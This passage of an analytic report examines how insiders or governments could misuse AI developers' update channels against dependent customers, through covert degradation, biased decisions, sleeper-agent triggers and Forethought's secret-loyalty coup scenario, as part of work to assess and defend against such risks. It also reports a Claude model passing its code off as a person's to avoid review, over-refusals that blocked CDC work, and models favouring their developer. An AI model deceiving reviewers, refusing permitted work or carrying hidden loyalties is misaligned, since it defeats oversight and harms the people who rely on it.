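For the benefits agency, the most important restriction is that METR cannot see customer data. If an insider changed the model's behavior for one customer, the clearest evidence would be in that customer's requests and replies. METR might still hear about the edit from an engineer, or find it if its access covers system prompts and release logs and someone there is looking.

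OpenAI started with shorter projects. On November 16 it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months checking whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own training or oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for behavior such as deception. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyze models during training. Depending on the project, assessors may see source code, training data and unfinished models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

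Critics say this falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but agreed that the program does not meet the pledge.

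Even with full access, these projects would test whether a model might work against OpenAI, while the agency also has to worry about someone at OpenAI using the model against the agency. An evaluator reading training data might find signs of a secret loyalty, and an employee acting alone would have to allow for that. Leaders are in a stronger position because they choose the evaluators and negotiate what the evaluators can see.

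### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this.

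The committee is the body that could restrain a chief executive, because the internal team and the auditors report to it. Its power depends on who appoints the directors. A controlling owner may soon remove a director who blocks the owner's project.

The wording also leaves room for a company's leaders to push changes of their own. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies' promise of controls to "ensure that their technology behaves as intended". The July version of Grok was, at least in its politics, partly behaving as its owner intended. The risks the signatories named are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. They did not name an insider quietly changing a model's instructions, although a thorough auditor could check for that when reviewing internal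 controls.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. OpenAI has said that its November projects support its commitments under the accord, which makes them one of the few visible steps so far. Amodei has since called for legislation requiring testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

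### Employees who refuse or report

An order from senior leaders usually passes through several people, any of whom could object. This is probably the strongest internal check on leadership, but it depends on employees recognizing that something is wrong, and fewer people can report an edit when fewer know its purpose. An engineer asked to "tighten income checks" for one district, for example, may see a routine policy change.

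Embedded evaluators could give worried employees someone to tell. At OpenAI this is awkward, because if an employee whom the company has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that they have a process for getting the company's response to things they learn informally. An engineer who wanted to report an executive might still prefer a journalist or a regulator. That engineer's legal protection would depend on employment and AI law.

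### Rules that the model itself should follow

Anthropic has also tried to make the model a check on its own developer. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to behave. It wants Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It also wants Claude to treat people as having no legitimate authority over it if they bypass the company's official processes for training and deploying it.

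Training puts these rules into the weights, so they could get in the way of an engineer who can edit a prompt but cannot start a training run. If the engineer told the benefits agents to refuse claims from supporters of an opposition party, Claude might decline. It would be much less likely to object to stricter income checks in a district where many of those supporters live, because each agent sees only one claim and a plausible instruction, and has no way to learn the engineer's reason.

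The rules offer much less protection against people who control training, because those people can train a new version without the rules. Anthropic asks Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown, even if the company itself is behaving badly. This is reasonable, because a model that resisted its developer's corrections could not be trusted when the model was at fault. But leaders who wanted a more obedient Claude could therefore order one, and the existing Claude is supposed not to resist. They would need a training run and the staff to carry it out, which takes longer and involves more potential witnesses than editing a prompt.

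## How many organizations one change reaches, and how fast they could switch

An insider who gets a change past a developer's reviewers gains much more power over customers whose work depends on the model than over customers who barely use it. Surveys of AI use do not separate the two groups.

### Use and dependence

The broadest figures for American businesses come from a survey that the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. At the end of July 2026, 22% of firms used AI. From December 2025 to early May, the share was between 17% and 20%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Earlier figures are not comparable, because until November 2025 the bureau asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that uses a chatbot only to write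 advertisements would count now, but might well have answered no to the old question.

That percentage also counts every firm equally, whatever its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the same survey, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when larger employers count for more. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share was 50% to 60%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of workers said they used generative AI at work in November 2025. This is higher than either overall share for firms, presumably in part because some workers use chatbots that their employers do not know about.

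The consulting firm McKinsey reported in August 2026 that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. This figure is more relevant here because agents act on their answers, but companies decide for themselves what counts as scaling.

An organization depends on a model if its work stops or goes wrong when the model changes. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of the firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions, but those firms may still depend on it. For example, a benefits agency might use AI only to sort claims, and applicants would still lose money if the sorting went wrong.

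Government agencies use some AI tools widely without depending on them much. StateChat, the State Department's internal chatbot, had more than 62,000 users by June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook*. Staff use it to summarize, draft and translate, all of which they can do more slowly without it. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs USAi, a platform for testing models, so losing a model there interrupts experiments more than public services.

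The military's GenAI.mil platform also seems to support fairly simple work. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that the platform had no API access and that they could not build agents with it or connect it to an inbox. The same official said that Claude, on a home computer, did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The platform's limits may not last, since a GenAI.mil task force was already training sailors to build agents in July.

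### What determines how far a change reaches

Three developers receive most of what businesses spend on language models. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic had 40% of this spending, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and these percentages may have changed a lot since then. Multiplying the 40% by the Census Bureau's 22% would not give the share of American firms that Anthropic can reach, because a few software companies may account for much of the spending and many firms buy from more than one developer.

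The share of a developer's customers that a change reaches at once depends on the update channel. New weights behind an alias reach only the customers who call that alias, but withdrawing a model can reach every customer. Few organizations can have come to depend on Fable 5 before Anthropic suspended it in June 2026, because the model was three days old. Withdrawing a model that customers had built on for a year would do far more damage.

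Customers with very different needs may also share one set of safeguards. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used Anthropic's ordinary commercial model. Safeguards designed for the general public interfered with the agency's work by causing the model to refuse some prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency thought Anthropic had done this deliberately, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

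Many organizations use a model through another company's product. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, used a product from Andesite AI to help investigate cybersecurity incidents. Andesite used Claude Sonnet through Amazon Bedrock, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. The Bedrock customer chooses when to change versions, and here that would be Andesite. Even if the department had a strict policy of pinning model versions, it could still have received new weights whenever Andesite switched.

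Buyers may not know which model they are using. FedScoop reviewed the AI inventories that 20 federal agencies published for 2025. About half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, and FedScoop thought this was almost certainly an undercount. The Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, although about 100 of its engineers were writing code with Anthropic's products. The Defense Department had to order its contractors to find out and report how much they relied on Anthropic.

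Agents increase the effect of a change because they can act before anyone reads their output. If a new version of StateChat wrote poor summaries, thousands of diplomats would have a chance to notice, but if the benefits agency's agents began refusing more claims, the refusal letters could go out before anyone noticed. The State Department plans to move toward agents that work together without a user starting them, but its example is a diplomat drafting a cable with their help, so a person would still read the result.

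### What makes switching slow

A customer's switching time is how long it needs to move its work from one model to another. The benefits agency's contractor could change the model name in the agents' requests within minutes, but several other parts of the switch take longer.

The contractor wrote the system prompt by testing it on one model and fixing what went wrong. Another model may respond differently to the same words. Told to pass on any claim with a missing document, it might treat an unsigned form as missing when the old model did not. Running the 500 old claims through the new model would take hours, but caseworkers would then have to review each disagreement and decide which model was right. One run may not be enough if the new model's answers vary. In a Reuters report carried by Military Times, *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), an IT contractor who works with the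 military complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query.

Security approval can take the longest. The State Department spent roughly a year getting permission for StateChat to handle sensitive information. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing military system could take 12 to 18 months. An agency can avoid most of this wait if it has already approved a second model inside the same system.

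Staff also have to learn how the new model behaves and rebuild what they made with the old one. Pentagon developers stood to lose agents they had created to search large amounts of data. Connections to databases need work too. The contractor would have to check that the new model sends correct requests to the income database and reads the results correctly.

The tasks involved in switching models overlap, so adding up the time each one takes would overstate the total. An organization with a tested fallback might switch in an afternoon, while one that has never tried another model might need most of a year.

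### How civilian agencies removed Claude

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of Claude. He allowed a six-month phase-out for the Defense Department and other agencies using it. Many civilian agencies cut access immediately.

GSA suspended Claude on USAi that day, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) blocked it. The Department of Health and Human Services, which had given Claude to all its staff in December, said it would disable the service but keep users' history, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. By the following Monday, the Treasury and the State Department were also dropping Claude. Republic World's *State Department Switches To OpenAI As US Agencies Start Phasing Out Anthropic* (2026) reported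 that the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were too. Veterans Affairs suspended access on Tuesday, March 3.

These dates measure how quickly an agency can stop using a model, not how quickly it can switch to another. OPM stopped within hours because it was only trying Claude out, and its spokeswoman expected no effect on its work. The Treasury's engineers did switch, to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and a spokesman said the migration had "proceeded easily". He was describing compliance with a presidential order, so he had little reason to mention problems, but the claim is plausible because programmers read and test the code they get and competing coding tools were easy to buy.

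The State Department also switched within days. It had built its chatbot, StateChat, to work with several models, and it replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The change left StateChat with information only up to May 2024, according to an internal document cited in TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer available*. A diplomat asking about a recent election could have received an answer nearly two years out of date, unless StateChat found newer documents. OpenAI is now retiring GPT-4.1 too, so the department may have to switch again.

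Other agencies had fewer alternatives. NASA was testing a Claude chatbot at one of its centers and planned another elsewhere, and it was unclear whether either had a second model ready. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Claude. This is the clearest civilian example of work stopping, although the cause was an order and not a fault in the model.

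Contractors had to switch too. One of Anthropic's partners moved a Food and Drug Administration contract to a competing model. Defense technology companies began replacing Claude within days, according to Capital Brief. Trade associations opposing the government's order told the district court that contracts had ended and that their members' workflows were in "disarray", but they gave no total cost.

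The court suspended the order on March 26, 27 days after Trump issued it. By then most of the agencies named in the case had cut at least some access to Claude. The injunction allowed agencies to use Claude again but could not restore habits, contracts or half-built tools. In October GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic, offering agencies 40% off Claude's usage charges with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

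### How the Defense Department removed Claude

The Defense Department relied on Claude much more heavily. When the dispute began, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the department's classified systems. In early March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Only Davies could grant an exception, and only for critical work with "no viable alternative", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Contractors had the same deadline for their defense work.

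The removal had hardly begun when the California court issued its injunction. On March 17 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Claude products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The injunction did not require the military to keep using Claude. According to MeriTalk, a site covering government technology, a separate appeals court refused in April to pause the department's own ban, so the removal continued.

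Claude was part of Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that the military uses to analyze intelligence and choose targets. Analysts gave Claude data from sources such as satellite images and drone footage. Palantir had used Claude Code to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows, so it had to rebuild parts of the software as well as replace the model. Elsewhere in the Pentagon, staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel.

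On September 10, after the deadline had passed, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago". The department announced on October 5 that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, just over seven months after Trump's order. But people familiar with the work told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and several described Claude as part of Maven (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, carried by MyJoyOnline). Michael had reason to present the removal as a success, and the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous, so it remains unclear when Maven stopped using Claude.

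Seven months is probably longer than the technical work required. Some staff deliberately moved slowly because they preferred Claude or expected the two sides to settle. The department was also using Claude in a war, which made any interruption dangerous. But few customers could put as much money and senior attention into switching as the Pentagon did. Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18 months now looks too high for an urgent replacement, although officials have not said whether they shortened the usual approval process.

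The Pentagon could take seven months to replace Claude because it had copies that Anthropic could not shut down, and these kept working in the meantime. A customer of a developer-hosted model has only as long as the developer gives it, and Anthropic usually gives about 60 days. With that much notice, a customer that was as dependent as the Pentagon and switched at the same speed would have spent about five months without a working system.

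Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. The department now uses several, and he said Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. Having several models makes switching faster only if staff test each one on the work it might take over. For the benefits agency, that would mean running the old claims through a second model every time the prompt changed and paying caseworkers to check the results.

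### The CrowdStrike comparison

The best-known case of one update disrupting many organizations came from ordinary software. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Falcon, a program that runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks. Computers that loaded the file crashed and could not restart normally. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines failed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments because the failed machines included ones they depended on.

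The number of people or machines an update reaches is a poor guide to the damage without knowing what they were using the software for. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o reached a product with 500 million weekly users, but it did not ground any airlines. Most of those users were reading a chatbot's replies and could ignore a bad one.

CrowdStrike let customers stay one or two versions behind the newest release of Falcon, but this did not protect them because the setting covered only the program, and the fault was in a data file that CrowdStrike sent separately to everyone. An agency that pins a model snapshot has a similar gap, because the developer can still change the filters and routing around the model. CrowdStrike later promised to send such files out in stages and to give customers more control over when they received them. An AI developer can release filters and prompts gradually too.

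Computer crashes are obvious, and CrowdStrike withdrew the file that caused them after 78 minutes. But a model that had started to refuse valid claims would go on producing neat, plausible decisions, so an agency using it would have no reason to switch, however quickly it could do so.

Repairs would also go differently. CrowdStrike's file disabled customers' own computers, and technicians had to fix many of them one at a time. A developer that hosts its model can restore the old version on its own servers. The benefits agency's computers would have kept working throughout, but restoring the model would not recall letters already sent. The flattering version of GPT-4o was in use for up to five days, long enough for the agency to have decided several thousand claims. Caseworkers would have to find the wrongly decided claims and reopen them by hand.

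## What insiders could gain from the update channel

CrowdStrike's faulty file was an accident and did not benefit the company. Someone who disrupted customers on purpose would need to turn the disruption into money, power or an advantage over a rival. An insider at an AI developer could try this in four main ways: withdrawing a model or threatening to, lowering its quality for chosen customers, slightly biasing a large number of decisions, and making agents refuse or fail at a chosen moment.

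How much an insider gains from each use of the update channel depends partly on how many customers it reaches and how fast. The insider also has to consider how long the act would stay secret, how many colleagues would have to help, and whether customers would leave afterwards, ending the insider's hold over them.

### Withdrawing a model or threatening to

A company can quickly withdraw a hosted model from all its customers, though not from customers who hold their own copies. Anthropic took less than five hours to cut off everyone who used Fable 5. Nobody can hide a withdrawal, which limits who can profit from it. An engineer might be able to cause an outage, but colleagues would restore the service and look for whoever caused it. To extort a customer, an insider would have to keep the model offline until the customer gave in, and only the people who run the company could do that.

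In two recent cases, AI companies acted against customers that a competitor was buying. In June 2025 Anthropic blocked Windsurf, which makes programming tools, from using Claude after news that OpenAI would buy it. The purchase later fell through, though not necessarily because of the cutoff.

The other case involved Cursor, a programming tool that OpenAI had supplied with models for nearly four years. SpaceX, which also owns xAI, bought Cursor in August 2026 for $60 billion. On August 28 OpenAI told SpaceX that it planned to stop supplying Cursor on November 12. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. The Cursor contract let OpenAI cancel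 within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed and withheld new models during that period, including Astra, its most capable.

The cutoff never took effect. On November 12, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On December 2, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, will offer the GPT-6 models, including Astra. In return, SpaceX accepted stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their output, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

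OpenAI seems to have won tighter terms, but it agreed to supply the models it had been withholding. The companies did not publish the protections or the price, so outsiders cannot tell who did better. TechCrunch, as relayed by Clubic, guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue from a popular tool before going public, and that SpaceX wanted to protect a product it had just paid a lot for. Cursor could also have carried on without OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that Cursor had released Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceX's AI unit in July and offered it on every plan.

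A benefits agency with no second model would be easier to frighten, but it has little to offer an extortionist. The obvious demand is a higher price, which a developer can seek legally by retiring a cheap model. OpenAI is closing GPT-5 mini on December 11, 2026. The replacement it recommends costs four times as much for input text and two and a half times as much for output text, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Customers can avoid that increase by switching to another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, which costs less than GPT-5 mini. To demand something illegal, such as a favorable ruling, the developer would have to approach officials, and any of them could call the police.

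### Lowering quality for chosen customers

Anthropic built a version of this into Fable 5. The model's system card, a 319-page document on its capabilities and safety released with it in June 2026, disclosed that Fable would quietly give weaker help with certain requests about developing advanced AI, such as designing specialized chips or systems for training large models. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to build competing models. Fable's other filters notify the user, but the limits on AI development were "not visible to the user", according to wording quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026).

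Anthropic listed three ways it could change a model's behavior. It could alter the prompt, add a steering vector (a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal calculations in one direction while it writes), or train a small set of extra weights, a technique called parameter-efficient fine-tuning. None of these requires replacing the main weights, so the same model could work well for one customer and badly for another at the same time.

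Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The limits applied to requests about a particular subject. But requests to a developer-hosted model also include the customer's account details, so similar software could select customers by name.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) described a backlash within hours, including from AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Anthropic apologized the day after the release and said it would make the limits visible. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), dated June 11, describes a filter that hands these requests to an Opus model, as the other filters do.

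The critics had read about the limits in Anthropic's own document and had not noticed them while using Fable. An insider with a private motive would leave such limits out of the system card. Staff at Anthropic built the limits for an announced policy with a safety rationale, so a leader with a plausible reason can probably get people there to do this kind of work. An engineer acting alone would have to get it past whoever reviews changes to the filters.

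Insiders would gain most clearly by weakening the model their competitors use. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's. An insider who did the same to a newspaper or a political party would gain much less, because the staff there would have a poor assistant and might switch to another without learning why. The outcry over 0.03% of traffic also suggests that proof of a secret version would drive away many customers it didn't target.

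### Tilting many decisions slightly

Suppose the benefits agency receives 4,000 claims a week and its agents refuse 800 of them. If an insider made them refuse one more claim in every hundred, the agency would send out 40 extra refusals a week, about 2,000 a year. Forty more refusals would probably not stand out in any one week, and the applicants would have no reason to connect their cases.

This is the easiest use to keep secret, and customers would not leave while it stayed secret. On the developer's own products, an insider could add the tilt by editing a prompt, which might take only one or two people. To reach customers that use Bedrock or hold their own copies, the insider would have to train the tilt into the weights, which takes longer and involves more colleagues. The developer also cannot see those customers' prompts, so the insider could not test the tilt on them, and a tilt that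 works on one wording of a task may disappear or become obvious on another.

Refusing 2,000 families their housing money would hurt them badly without earning the insider anything. An insider gains from tilting a model's decisions only when those decisions are worth something to the insider, for example when officials use the model to compare bids and a friend's company is bidding. A small preference of this kind can even arise without anybody adding it. The *System Card* reports that, in automated tests, Claude models tended to show a more positive view of Anthropic and its leadership than of other leading developers. Anthropic did not think this amounted to a tendency to undermine its rivals. Because such preferences can arise by accident, an insider could pass off a deliberate tilt as a quirk of training.

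Insiders could also gain political influence. Grok's answers shifted after its owner complained about them, though unevenly, and nobody has shown that the answers changed anyone's vote.

Anthropic has considered whether Claude could undermine decisions inside a major government by shaping the information that reaches officials. It was worried about a model that had bad goals or that an outside adversary had tampered with, and it judged the risk from its models as a whole to be very low. One reason was that governments adopt new technology cautiously, which would also limit an insider. Anthropic also expected users to notice clumsy recommendations or suspicious reasoning. That is less reassuring against an insider, who could test a biased model beforehand and remove whatever looked clumsy.

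### Making agents refuse or fail at a chosen moment

If the developer hosts the model, an insider could add a rule that blocks one customer's requests on a certain date. If the customer holds its own copy, the insider would have to train a trigger into the weights before delivery, such as a phrase the agents will read in a document. Researchers have built such models experimentally, called "sleeper agents", which hide a behavior until the right conditions appear.

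A hidden trigger that stopped a model's agents would probably go unnoticed until an insider used it. The customer would then stop trusting the model, so the insider could expect to use the trigger only once. Stopping a benefits agency's agents for a day would create a backlog, which would be useful only to someone who had planned something else for that day. An insider who knew when a bank's agents would stop could bet against the bank's shares in advance, but investigators could then compare the trading records with the developer's logs. The trigger would probably be most valuable during a war or a struggle for power, when a few hours of confusion could matter more than the loss of every customer.

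| Use | Reach | Speed | Secrecy | Help needed | Effect on later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a model | All customers of hosted models; no customer-held copies | Hours | None | The company's leaders | Customers look for a second supplier |
| Lowering quality | Chosen customers, most easily on developer-hosted models | Probably hours once the software exists | Good unless the customer compares models | Staff who run the filters | Ends for the target on discovery, and others may leave |
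| Tilting decisions | Potentially everyone who shares a prompt or a set of weights | Months to add up | Best of the four | One or two people for a prompt; a training team for weights | None until discovery |
| Failing at a chosen moment | One customer or many, including customer-held copies if training put the trigger there | Immediate, after long preparation | Good until the moment comes | One or two people for a rule on the developer's servers; a training team for weights | Probably works once |

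### When AI replaces the people who might refuse

In all of these cases the customer still employs people who can step in. Caseworkers can reopen a claim, and an officer can ignore a strange recommendation. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the Oxford research center Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar asked what would happen once AI had taken over such jobs.

Anyone trying to seize power today needs soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that do the same jobs could all obey one person. This could happen openly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state insists during a crisis that military robots follow the orders of the commander-in-chief. The builders train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which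 comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

The other route is a secret loyalty, and the person best placed to create one is an executive at a leading developer. Forethought describes it in stages:

- The executive replaces researchers with AI systems that follow instructions, so that few people or none see how the company trains its next model.
- The executive orders these systems to make the next model secretly loyal.
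- That model helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on.
- Eventually a government or an army buys one of the successors, or uses it to design weapons.

A buyer's tests would not reveal an insider's secret control over a model that was built to pass them and to act only when the insider told it to. An auditor might also find nothing if it had weaker AI than the developer or no access to the training data.

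Davidson has also explained why a plotter would not need the whole army. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he draws on Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that soldiers want to be on the winning side and avoid a bloodbath, so plotters try to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded, for instance by capturing radio stations and announcing victory. Davidson thinks it would be enough if 10% of an automated force were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

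In a coup, the update channel could serve the same purpose as a radio station. If military officers took their strategic advice from a single AI system, whoever controlled its updates could use every copy to tell them at the same moment that the coup had broad support. Doing this once could be worth losing every customer to the insiders behind it.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson argued that AI would also weaken a country's reasons to treat its people well, because the country's competitiveness would no longer depend on an empowered and healthy population. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* estimates a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. This is a personal judgment, and there are no past cases to check it against.

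### Which of the assumptions hold in late 2026

The argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. The two kinds of loyalty also matter only if governments and armies use such systems. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that AI fell far short of this, and that people could then train only basic, easily detected deception into a model. Inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing would have been very difficult.

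AI has advanced fastest in hacking, where OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face, and is further behind in research. In June Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing its scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. One shortcoming it listed is relevant to internal controls, because Claude had tried to pass its code off as a person's to avoid a second review. Anthropic later estimated that Claude leads 26% of its AI development tasks, so this is changing quickly, but many people can still see how the company trains its models.

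Governments have mostly not handed AI the decisions that matter in a coup. Diplomats read what StateChat drafts, and soldiers still carry out the orders based on Maven's analysis. For a time, the military's classified systems depended on Claude alone. Forethought had recommended that governments build military AI with systems from several independent companies, and the Pentagon has since moved toward several suppliers, though for reasons unrelated to coups.

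Forethought's third concern, that a few people might have exclusive use of the strongest AI, partly matches the situation in 2026. When the government let Mythos 5 return in June, more than 100 American companies and federal agencies received access (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). That is limited access for a product, but it includes far too many people for a conspiracy. The groups small enough to watch are inside the developers, where some employees can use models that nobody outside has.

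### Why the gains might be small

The risk of losing customers and company value strongly discourages an AI company's leaders from misusing updates in ways customers can see, but it does little to deter a tilt or a secret drop in quality, because customers cannot punish the company for a change they have not noticed. The company depends on its customers' trust, and its leaders own much of the value that visible sabotage would destroy. In its latest funding round before the Fable 5 suspension, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A chief executive who sabotaged one agency would risk most of that value, and the agency could switch to a rival.

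Employees are a better safeguard in those cases. Davidson and his colleagues accept this, which is why they worry about AI replacing the employees. Their critics have the stronger position for now, because the developers still employ many people who could speak out. The critics' position weakens with each job a company automates, even if no executive is planning anything improper.

The state's power is the most serious obstacle for insiders. An insider who makes an agency's AI agents fail still has no police, no courts and no claim to office. Banks can freeze extorted money, and the police can arrest the extortionist. A government can also take over the company or order its cloud providers to act.

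Davidson answers that an arrest depends on people who are willing to make it, and that automated police and soldiers might obey somebody else. But the government would first have to automate its police and army, with few people able to switch the machines off. This would take years and many officials would know about it, so legislators and judges would have time to object. Forethought replies that fear of a rival's army could rush the decision, and that leaders have their own reasons for wanting obedient systems. The two sides disagree mainly about whether governments will automate the use of force before they can check whom the machines obey, and nothing that happened in 2026 settles this.

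A secret loyalty also has to survive updates. Developers replace most models within a couple of years, so an insider who had corrupted one version would soon have to corrupt another. Each time, more people could witness it, unless AI does the training and passes the loyalty on, as in Forethought's scenario. AI did not train models by itself in 2026.

A determined leader could remove some of the safeguards that Forethought proposes, such as audits for secret loyalties. Forethought responds that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. The same seems true of smaller abuses. An engineer who would never build a secret system for degrading a rival's answers might misuse one that already existed.

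### When a government uses the channel

The power that lets a state stop a rogue executive also lets it use the developer's update channel for its own purposes. Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, alongside company leaders and military officials. A government can give the company an order without placing anyone inside it, and employees who would report a rogue executive may feel legally bound to comply.

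The suspension of Fable 5 shows what such an order can achieve. According to a Politico report that Bove cites, Amodei had resisted requests to take the model off the market voluntarily. The Commerce Department's order forced it off the market in an evening. By the time the government lifted the controls, Anthropic had promised to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

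It is hard to say how much of this resulted from the order, because US officials had already helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release. Still, of the cutoffs described here, this one has the clearest link to concessions, and the government gained from it rather than the supplier. The order also left a lasting threat, as Bove noted that investors in Anthropic would have to consider the chance that the government would switch off its models again.

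Anthropic said at the time that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It said the Fable order did not meet that standard. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private companies, against Anthropic.

Customers could see that Fable was gone, but they would have much more trouble noticing if a government ordered a developer to give a foreign ministry weaker answers or slanted advice. No such order to an AI developer is publicly known. Carrying one out would take only a few engineers, and the government could forbid them to talk about it. For a benefits agency outside the United States that uses an American developer's servers, such an order may be a more realistic danger than a rogue employee. Two-person approval at the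 developer would not prevent it, because both people would be following a legal order.

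## Detecting a change the developer has not announced

A foreign ministry receiving slanted advice, or a benefits agency whose AI agents had begun to refuse a few more claims, would have to detect the change without inside information from the developer. Its chances of doing so depend mostly on how large the change is and how many requests it affects.

### Changes people notice in ordinary use

People notice a change without testing when it is strange or makes requests fail. Users took a few hours to spot Grok's replies about South Africa, and Willison's script recorded the loss of Fable 5 within about a minute.

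A gradual or partial decline takes longer to identify, even for the developer. In 2025, infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Nobody identified the bugs for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst point (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*).

The benefits agency has less evidence than the developer, but it could still count successful appeals in each district every week. However, appeals arrive late, and they reveal only some errors because nobody appeals against a payment they should not have received.

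### Comparing answers to fixed prompts

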